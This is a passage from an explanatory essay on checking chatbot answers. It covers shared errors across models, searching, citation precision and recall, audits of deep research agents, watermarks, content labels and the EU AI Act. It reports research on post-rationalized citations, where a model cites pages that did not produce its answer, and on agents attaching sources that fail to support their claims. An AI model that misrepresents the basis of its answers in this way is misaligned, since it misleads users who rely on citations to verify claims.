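*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for the chance that two models accept the same false claim. When both error rates are 10 per cent, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so ρ is about 0.56 in the example where both sources are wrong on the same 6 questions in 100.

Recent top models come very close to that figure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better, using 400 pairs whose right answer was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (uncertainty range 0.42 to 0.68). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Choosing the better response is a different task from working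 out a dose, so the figure may not carry over, but it suggests that agreement between two leading chatbots raises the chance that their answer is right by a few percentage points, not the nine that independence would give.

Using a model from a different company seems to reduce shared errors only a little or not at all. In the same experiments, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) did find a difference among 15 models on a mix of benchmarks, with correlations of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families. On a harder test, the gap shrank to 0.40 against 0.38. *HalluScore* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions, found that two models from one family often invented facts on the same questions, with overlaps of 62 to 67 per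 cent for the Claude, DeepSeek and Grok pairs. It also found that GPT-5 made fewer and more distinctive errors of this kind, which does not fit the idea that better models always err more alike.

Even a real drop in correlation may not help the user much. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in a pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.8 per cent for pairs within a family. Another way of reading the verdicts reversed the order. The gain is small because, by the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest come from how often each model is wrong.

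Asking many models may add little independent evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and calculated that the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if they had been independent. Human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent voters on the same measure, although this comparison favours them because Kohli took the majority view of 100 annotators as the truth. Chen gave 67 models a set of 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those problems. A faulty answer key would look the same as a shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of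 Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this on rough numerical estimates, where different small models' errors correlated at 0.59, and found that suspect answers in the key explained little of the shared error.

Models also share errors in programming and forecasting. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined references to nonexistent software in Rust programs written by models. It found that 55 per cent of the invented module names appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25 per cent of the other inventions. A programmer who checks such a name with a second model may therefore be wrongly told that it exists. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 over 568 questions, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

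Asking a different model is probably better than asking the same one twice. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's deviations on 62 tasks, although a cluster of weaker models correlated at 0.90. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that the probability a second model assigned to an answer predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that getting the same answer from a model over repeated attempts was only a weak sign of correctness, and least useful for the most consistent of the leading models.

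Hossain and colleagues also found nearly independent errors (a correlation of 0.07) when they paired a leading model with a small, openly available one. But the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time, against 89 per cent for the leading ones. On those averages, the formula implies that the two would disagree on about 35 questions in 100 and that the leading model would be right on about 29 of those, so most disagreements would be false alarms for its user. Agreement would raise her confidence from 89 to about 93 per cent, slightly less than agreement with a second leading model would, so independence helps little if the other source is poor.

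A user can detect some errors that two models share by asking each about a claim and its opposite. If both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72", both have made an error, and she can tell without knowing any arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to set a minimum on shared error. The method misses models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as a model confidently mistaken about a dose would.

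### Opening the cited pages

Opening a cited page tests whether the answer reports it faithfully, but the page itself can be wrong, as the clinic's misprint showed. Suppose that 98 per cent of clinic handouts give the right dose and a chatbot reports them faithfully 90 per cent of the time. Ignoring lucky mistakes, its answers are right about 88 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.90). A parent who opens the handout and finds the same dose for the same medicine can raise her confidence to 98 per cent, but rereading the handout cannot raise it further. The chatbot is like Goldman's follower, and the handout is like the guru. To test the handout, she needs a source that would differ from it if it were wrong, such as the manufacturer's leaflet.

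Several citations may all depend on one source. Harvey and colleagues found in 2018 that 80 per cent of 45 blogs denying climate science cited one other blog, Polar Bear Science, whose author had done no original research on the subject. In four experiments, *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were equally confident in a conclusion whether the agreement behind it came from independent primary sources or from one. A reader can often do better by checking where each page got its figure, because two pages that report separate measurements are better evidence than ten that link to the same press release.

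If the system wrote its answer first and then looked for pages that matched, the pages' agreement with the answer is partly a result of the search. The same kind of search can also find pages that support a false answer.

### Searching again

A fresh search may return pages that share the chatbot's errors, even though the parent chooses the search words and the chatbot did not choose the pages. A model, possibly the same one, may have written them, or they may all repeat a single source. She may also read a summary before any page. Someone who checks a Gemini answer on Google, for example, can see an AI Overview from the same company's models, which may draw on some of the pages listed below it. How often each of these happens is uncertain and must vary by subject, and a reader usually cannot tell from the results page.

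Summaries can also hide whether several people reported something separately. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers, the discussion site's AI search, three times each. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent, and rewrote them with much less first-person language. Prominence on such sites depends partly on early votes, which influence later ones. Twelve patients who each describe the same side effect are good evidence, but a summary with the words "users report" could rest on twelve patients or on one popular comment, and the reader has to follow its links to find out.

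Searching online could mislead people well before AI summaries existed. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, mostly within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the truth. In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a random half of the participants to search online before judging. They were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the other half to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19 per cent.

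Three further experiments had people judge an article, search, and judge it again. Belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points for new articles, 6.6 points for the same articles three to six months later, and 6.7 points for articles about COVID-19. In the second of the five experiments, 17.6 per cent of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. In the last experiment, participants had to search on Google while a browser extension recorded their results, and the effect was larger, at 10.7 points.

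The extension also showed that belief rose among people whose results contained at least 10 per cent unreliable news sites, as rated by the service NewsGuard, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. About 9 per cent of searches consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77 per cent of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. For an article about an "engineered famine", 63 per cent of searches that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while searches for "famine" without it returned none. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to search for the headline. Aslett and colleagues point out that they did not assign people to good or bad results, so those who got bad results may have differed in other ways.

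Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 points in the last, somewhat more than it raised belief in false ones. In the three experiments where people had already given a judgement, belief in true articles rose by only 2 to 5 points, less than belief in false ones, and in two of the three that rise could have been due to chance. Searching thus behaved much like Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, since it tended to move people towards belief whether the article was true or false. Pages that share a headline's odd phrasing tend to share its origin, which would explain why a headline makes such a bad search term. Pasting a chatbot's sentence into a search engine probably carries a similar risk, although the participants were checking news, not AI answers.

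Searching does not always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of 104 people, viewers' average credibility rating for misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched the internet. Those viewers had doubted the videos from the start, and plenty of reliable material about the pandemic was available by then. But Aslett and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment had the opposite result, so extensive coverage of a subject does not guarantee that searching will help. A parent who searches for the medicine's name and strength and goes to the manufacturer's page is doing something quite different from people who looked up a new rumour using its own wording.

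### Are independent sources becoming scarcer?

All of these checks depend on someone finding things out separately, which costs money. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) collects figures suggesting that AI answers are cutting off the income that funds this work. The marketing-software company Semrush reported that 93 per cent of searches in AI modes end without a click. The search-analysis company SISTRIX reported that the top result's share of clicks fell from 27 to 11 per cent where AI features were present. According to the internet company Cloudflare, Anthropic's crawler was collecting 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back by mid-2025. Some publishers reported losing 70 to 80 per cent of their search traffic.

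These numbers come from companies that sell services to websites and from the publishers who were hit hardest, and they measure visits, not how many people do original work. If lost income leads a newspaper to dismiss reporters and rewrite agency stories instead, it will stop being a separate source, but a count of pages would miss the change because its pages will remain online.

Bandara and colleagues also describe "epistemic recursion", in which AI systems read AI-written pages and produce more of them, so an early error seems to gain support. They argue that the web is heading this way but do not measure how far it has gone. In *Zero-click AI epistemic injustice and the governance of digital knowledge infrastructures*, Ozturkcan (2026) likewise argues on conceptual grounds that answers without visible sources narrow the range of authors readers encounter. Ozturkcan stresses that this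 depends on design and policy, and argues that prominent attribution and a share of the revenue for authors would reduce the harm.

Attempts to protect publishers' income have mixed effects on checking. A paywall prevents a parent who will not subscribe at two in the morning from checking an AI answer against the page. But it may also keep AI crawlers out, which makes the page less likely to have contributed to the answer and therefore a better check for anyone who can read it. Cloudflare's decision in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default and let sites charge them has the same benefit, and people can still open the pages. Dead links have no such benefit. When the original page behind a claim disappears, pages that repeated it may survive, and a reader can no longer tell that they had one origin.

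The danger is greatest for subjects whose independent sources depend on advertising, such as local news and product reviews. Dosing information is less at risk, because a manufacturer must supply a leaflet with the medicine whether or not anyone visits its website.

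## Do citations let a reader trace a claim?

Following a citation is the easiest check that chatbots offer. The parent sees a link beside "4 millilitres" and only has to click it. Whether the link leads to the claim's actual source depends on how the system produced the answer. A system with search works in several steps, and the connection between a claim and its source can be lost at any of them.

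### How a system produces a cited answer

The model first decides whether to search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A model that does not search produces both its answer and any links from what it retained from training.

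A model that searches turns the user's message into one or more queries. Amani and colleagues also studied conversations donated by 613 people. Nearly 80 per cent of the messages had more than 20 words, but almost all the queries had fewer than 15. Shortening usually helps a search, but if the parent says her bottle is the double-strength version and the query omits this, the search may return only pages about the ordinary one.

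The search engine then returns a list of pages that differs between chatbots. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. The system selects passages from these pages for the model to read. A passage can lose its context, for example if it includes "4 millilitres" but not the heading that gives the strength.

Next the model writes the answer, drawing on both the passages and its memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of attaching citations. Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages to cite. Others read some pages, write the answer, and then run a separate search for pages to cite. In both cases the citations cannot record what the model used, because the system looks for them only after writing the answer. In a third group, the model cites the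 pages it was given as part of its answer. Those citations may record what it used, but they are not guaranteed to.

A deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, repeats these steps and divides them among several models. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) followed claims through three such open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8 per cent of the passages copied from single pages had lost necessary context, whereas the notes that a "researcher" model wrote from several pages had mistakes in 70.8 per cent of sentences. Even so, 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports began with the model that put the report together. About 70 per cent of that model's errors concerned citations, such as leaving one out, and the rest were claims that its own material did not support. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own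 notes instead of a web page.

When Hirsch and colleagues told AI-Q's final model not to use information without a citation, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from about 65 to 70 per cent, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

### The source that supports a claim and the source that caused it

A page can support a claim without being where the claim came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped produce it. Suppose a chatbot answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that confirms this. If the chatbot took the answer from its training data and then searched for a page that agreed, the citation is correct but not faithful, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

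A reader cannot tell the two cases apart, because the answer and the link are the same in both. To detect the difference, Wallat and colleagues asked Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents, to answer questions and cite its sources. They then copied a few words from its answer into a different document and asked again. A model that cites what it used should ignore the added words. When the words were in a document that Command R+ had judged relevant but not cited, it cited that document in 57 per cent of the cases where it repeated the claim, compared with 12 per cent when they were in a random document.

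Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and checked how often it would have cited the same document without the planted words. The citation followed the planted words for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 3 per cent on a set with other web pages. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. Three search agents built on the same model and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

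These experiments show that post-rationalization happens, but not how common it is in the chatbots most people use. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more benign explanation for their results. Because the document does contain the planted words, a model that cites it may only be following its instruction to answer from the documents.

If the parent only wants to know whether the dose is right, a page that supports it is equally useful whether or not the model relied on it. Whether the model relied on the page matters when a source changes. If the clinic corrects its handout, a chatbot that took the dose from the handout should change its answer, but one that answered from memory may keep giving the old dose and cite another page. Anyone who used that citation to trace the mistake would be checking a page that didn't cause it.

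### Citation precision and citation recall

Most audits leave causes aside and ask whether the cited pages support the answer. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures for this:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

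The ALCE benchmark, which Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in the same year, tests how well models cite passages for each sentence they write. Hirsch and colleagues credit ALCE with the standard method of measuring recall.

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and require support for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". They count a citation that supports only part of a sentence towards precision if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none of them does so alone.

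Suppose the chatbot gives the parent four sentences with five citations, to pages A to E.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram. | A, B | A gives this dose; B is about teething |
| Doses must be at least four hours apart, with no more than four a day. | C, D | C gives only the interval; D gives only the daily limit |
| A child of 12 kilograms needs 4 millilitres. | E | E gives 4 millilitres, but for the 30-milligram version |
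| It starts to work within half an hour. | none | – |

The citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. Pages A, C and D count towards precision, which is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. A more lenient annotator might also accept page E, since it gives 4 millilitres for a child of that weight. Recall would then be 75 per cent and precision 80 per cent. All of that improvement would come from the one sentence that could lead a parent with the double-strength bottle to give twice the proper dose. Even perfect scores would not rule out a misprint on page A.

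A system can score well on citation recall or precision while scoring poorly on the other or failing to help the user. If it cited every page on the web for every sentence, it would have high recall and very low precision. If it copied its sources word for word, it would have high precision but might not answer the question. Liu and colleagues suspect that such copying explains why answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less accurate citations.

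The scores in "Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" are now mainly of historical interest. The paper tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries for each, and had people judge the citations. On average, 51.5 per cent of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

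### Which failures can a reader notice?

Precision counts all bad citations equally, but readers notice some much sooner than others. A dead link is the easiest to notice, because the reader only has to click on it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links given by ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025, and found that 5 to 18 per cent did not open. To separate invented links from pages that had gone offline, the study looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. The archive had no copy for 3 to 13 per cent of the links. The models probably made these up, although the archive also misses some real pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rate of such links and also gave the most links overall, about 113 per question.

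In a separate set of expert questions, 17.4 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare did not open, compared with 4.0 per cent on mathematics. Developers can largely fix this problem by giving models a tool for testing links. When Rao and colleagues did so with three models, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1 per cent. A smaller model also used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed the test.

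A link to a real page on another subject takes slightly longer to notice, because the reader has to open the page and look at it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool linked to a real case that another judge had decided, with a plaintiff called Luther.

It is harder to notice when a cited source is on the right subject but does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to three commercial tools for lawyers between March and May 2024. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it claimed. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 per cent of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent. LexisNexis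 had advertised its linked citations as "hallucination-free", which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about what counts as returning money from a fraudulent loan. The case is real and addresses this question, but the Supreme Court decided the opposite. A lawyer can catch an invented case, like those cited in *Mata v. Avianca*, by searching for it in a legal database. The same search would find *Robers*, so to catch this error she has to read the case, distinguish the court's decision from the arguments it describes, and compare the decision with the tool's answer.

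Sometimes reading the cited case is not enough either. Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for judging abortion restrictions. The case it cited had not been overturned, and a symbol marked it as still valid, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool sometimes gave a rule from an overruled case with no citation at all. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the answer first, then dropped citations to cases with a warning flag. If so, a feature meant to exclude bad sources also removed the best clue that the rule was no longer valid.

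A failure is hardest to notice when the source contains the claim but also a qualification that the answer omits. Lexis+ AI reported that a Missouri law had made unauthorised camping on state-owned land a crime, and it cited a case that describes this law. The Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. A reader who searched the document for the law would have found it and might have stopped there. The parent could also stop too soon on page E, where she would find "12 kilograms" beside "4 millilitres". She would look for the missing condition only if she already suspected that strengths vary.

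LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after these tests, so the error rates may no longer apply, but finding such errors still takes as much reading as before.

### What the audits of 2025 and 2026 found

Later audits cover general chatbots and deep research agents. These audits mostly use another language model to check whether a cited page supports a claim, because there are too many pages for people to read.

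In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine search and deep research systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. For each answer, they made two grids of statements against sources, one recording which sources each statement cited and the other recording which sources supported it. Comparing the grids showed which citations were accurate and which statements had no support in any listed source. Among the deep research agents, the share of relevant statements without support ranged from 12.5 per cent for GPT-5 to 97.5 per cent for Perplexity.

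The exact figures may be unreliable. In 100 checks, the judging model's verdicts correlated with people's at only 0.62. The Perplexity figure is also hard to reconcile with the audit's finding that 58 per cent of Perplexity's citations were accurate. At about six citations per report, that rate implies three or four statements with accurate citations, but on average less than one relevant statement per report had any support. For both findings to hold, almost all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the audit counted as irrelevant to the question.

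In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether a cited link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the facts in the claim. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links opened and more than 80 per cent of the pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 per cent supported the facts in the claim.

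They then varied how many tool calls (mostly searches and page visits) two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score for facts fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to 58. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent throughout. A reader who clicked on a few links and saw that the pages looked relevant would therefore have noticed no difference between the best and worst of these reports.

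Onweller and colleagues think that the models become overloaded and confuse facts from different pages. The scoring may also have contributed, because a citation at the end of a passage counts as the citation for every uncited sentence before it. If deeper searches led to longer passages, each citation would have had to support more sentences. More research does not always make citations worse. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, 12.5 per cent of relevant statements from GPT-5's deep research mode were unsupported, compared with 58.9 per cent from its ordinary search mode.

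The September 2026 study by Amani and colleagues comes closest to everyday use, since it includes real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as well as the 1,000 test prompts. They split the answers into single claims and first checked the citation immediately after each one. That citation supported 30 to 46 per cent of claims. Other pages cited in the same answer supported many of the rest. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14 to 53 per cent were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

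At least 15 to 20 per cent of claims had no support in any page from the search. These claims probably came from the model's memory, and they were less reliable. For ChatGPT, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported. More often than not, a user who clicks the nearest link will not find full support for the claim. The claim may still be true, and the model may have retrieved a page that supports it, but the user has no link to that page.

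### Why the rates differ

The invented dosing answer's score depends heavily on the scoring rules. Its precision was 60 per cent under Liu and colleagues' rules, which allow pages C and D to support a sentence jointly. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues judge each source separately, so if their judge required full support, only page A would pass and the score would be 20 per cent. However, if page A also mentioned that the medicine works within half an hour, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues would count the last sentence as supported because a listed source supports it, while Liu and colleagues would not, because the sentence has no citation.

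Magesh and colleagues scored whole responses, so a single false statement made an entire answer count as hallucinated. Longer answers have more room for error, which put Westlaw's answers, averaging 350 words, at greater risk than those from Lexis+ AI, averaging 219. The 33 per cent they reported is a share of responses and cannot be compared with a percentage of claims or citations.

The handling of doubtful cases also affects the results. Onweller and colleagues failed a citation if the judge was uncertain, whereas Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15 per cent of pages that their software could not read. Hirsch and colleagues avoided unreadable pages by using the copies that the systems had saved while working. They still found citation recall of 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent for their three systems, so systems differ even when they are scored the same way. The system with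 the lowest recall ran on a small model that often attached made-up statistics to real sources, but on a standard measure of report quality that system did about as well as the one with 28.5 per cent recall.

These rates may not apply to the models people use now. The newest models that Amani and colleagues tested came out between February and May 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. But newer models do not always cite better. In Onweller and colleagues' test of facts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54 per cent, while Opus 4.5 scored 77. GPT-5.4 scored 48 per cent, while GPT-5.2 scored 59. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Sonnet 4.5, though, scoring 59 per cent against 52.

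Invented links seem to be getting rarer. Using Rao and colleagues' categories, Amani and colleagues found that 1 to 2 per cent of citations were invented, compared with the earlier 3 to 13 per cent, though the questions were different. If this continues, readers will seldom meet invented links, the only failure they can detect just by clicking, and a working link will be even weaker evidence that the page supports the claim.

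## What can provenance signals show?

A citation can record where a claim came from. AI companies also attach information about origin to the content itself, as signed metadata, a hidden watermark or a visible label. Provenance signals like these can help show who or what made the content, what has happened to it since, and what evidence its claims rest on.

None of the answers settles whether the content is true. If a camera signed a photograph of the clinic's handout and nobody altered the file afterwards, the photograph would still show the misprinted dose. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) likewise distinguishes a file's provenance from its authenticity, which includes whether the content represents real events truthfully. Most widely used signals cover who made something and how it has changed, but few cover evidence, which matters most to someone checking a fact.

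### Signed metadata, watermarks and labels

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open standard for signed metadata called Content Credentials. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the camera or software that produces a file writes a manifest, a set of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. The camera or software binds the manifest to the file cryptographically and signs it, and a certificate links the signature to an organisation. Anyone with suitable software can check the signature and whether the file still matches the manifest.

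A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key made the statements attached to a file. Those statements could still be wrong, and a camera will sign a photograph even if the scene was staged. A missing credential proves almost nothing, because credentials are optional and files often lose them in ordinary use. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people could treat a missing credential as suspicious only if provenance tools covered all content, including what humans make.

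A watermark is part of the content, so it stays with the content when someone copies it. In an image it consists of changes too slight to see, and in text it is a pattern in the choice of words. Google DeepMind's SynthID has versions for both. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the version of the text method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" to describe a cold day. Normally it picks one of them at random. With watermarking, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can test whether the words fit the pattern more often than they would by chance.

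Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the key favours half of the candidate words at each point, and watermarked text uses a favoured word 60 per cent of the time. In a passage with 400 free choices, watermarked text averages 240 favoured words and ordinary text averages 200. Fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary passages would reach 240. With only 25 free choices, the averages are 15 and 12.5, and about one in five ordinary passages would reach 15, so the test is nearly useless at that length.

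Even a strong watermark result shows only that Claude probably had some part in the text. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that people often use Claude to translate or summarise other people's writing. If the detector finds nothing, the passage may be too short, or another company's model may have written it using a different key.

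Anyone can read a visible label, but its meaning depends on who attached it and why. A platform may have found metadata in the file, used software that guesses whether the content is AI-generated, or relied on the person who posted it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found 13 platforms that say they label AI content automatically, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, with a way to appeal when they wrongly label human work.

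| Signal | What a positive reading shows | What a missing signal shows | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Credentials | The holder of a signing key made these statements about this file | Almost nothing | Anyone with suitable software |
| Watermark | A particular company's system probably made or reworked the content | Little, especially for short text | Anyone the company gives access to a detector |
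| Visible label | A publisher, platform or uploader classed the content as AI-made | Little, unless labels cover nearly all AI content | Anyone who sees the content |

Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, 2026) examined signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprinting, which recognises a file by comparing it with known ones. Campus Technology's *No Foolproof Method Exists for Detecting AI-Generated Media* (2026) reported that no single technology could reliably tell AI-generated media from authentic media.

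### How often do signals reach the viewer?

Platforms frequently drop or ignore provenance signals. In a Washington Post test recorded in the AI Incident Database, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. No platform kept the credentials or let viewers see them, and only YouTube gave any indication of the video's origin.

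The publication Indicator ran a larger test in October 2025. It made 516 posts of AI-made images and videos across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 per cent. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest rate, labelling 67 per cent each. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

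Part of the problem is that companies record the same fact in different places. Meta's image generator used a metadata field defined by the press standards body IPTC. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they did not check that field. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found a similar mixture in files checked before upload. An OpenAI image had C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. A Meta image had only a metadata entry. An image from the Chinese service Kling AI had a visible watermark and a different kind of metadata that caused an error in the Content Credentials checking tool.

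The March figures let us estimate how much a missing label should reassure a viewer. Suppose 100 of 200 images in a feed are AI-made, and the platform never labels a real photograph by mistake. At LinkedIn's rate, 67 of the AI images get labels and 33 don't, so an unlabelled image has a 25 per cent chance of being AI-made (33 ÷ 133), compared with 50 per cent for any image in the feed. At Instagram's rate, the chance is still 46 per cent (86 ÷ 186). The true chances are probably higher, since Indicator used tools from large companies that have promised to mark their output.

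### How do people interpret labels?

Readers draw conclusions about whether a text is true from labels that describe only its origin. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults read text labeled as AI-generated, and the other half read unlabeled text. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. Trusting labeled text less can be reasonable if a reader has good reason to think that AI text is wrong more often, but she cannot tell from the label whether a particular text is wrong.

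*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people came to use labels on AI-generated images as a test of whether the claims they illustrated were true. The labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

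Unlabelled content can gain credibility because other content has a warning. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research on this "implied truth effect", which persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. On a platform that labels one in seven AI images, as Instagram did, the implied truth effect would give the other six some undeserved credibility.

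### What does European law require?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide it into four duties. Two fall on providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video so software can detect their origin.

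The other two duties fall on deployers, the organisations or people who use AI professionally. They must inform people exposed to systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. They must also disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule on text does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. All four duties have exceptions for certain law-enforcement uses. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

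Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that a separate ban on intimate deepfakes took effect on 2 December. The ban prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

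Developers can show that they comply with the marking duty by following a voluntary code of practice. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, Search Engine Journal reported, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted its section for providers. As recently as September 2025, only Google, Meta and Amazon were known to have deployed invisible watermarks, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). OpenAI had earlier dropped a plan to watermark text after almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users in a survey said they would use ChatGPT less.

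Anthropic now lists 19 Claude models that support text watermarks, and it applies the watermarks worldwide because it has no durable way to limit them to Europe. It also attaches Content Credentials to supported files. Some critics feared that watermarks would make writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, with a threshold set at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

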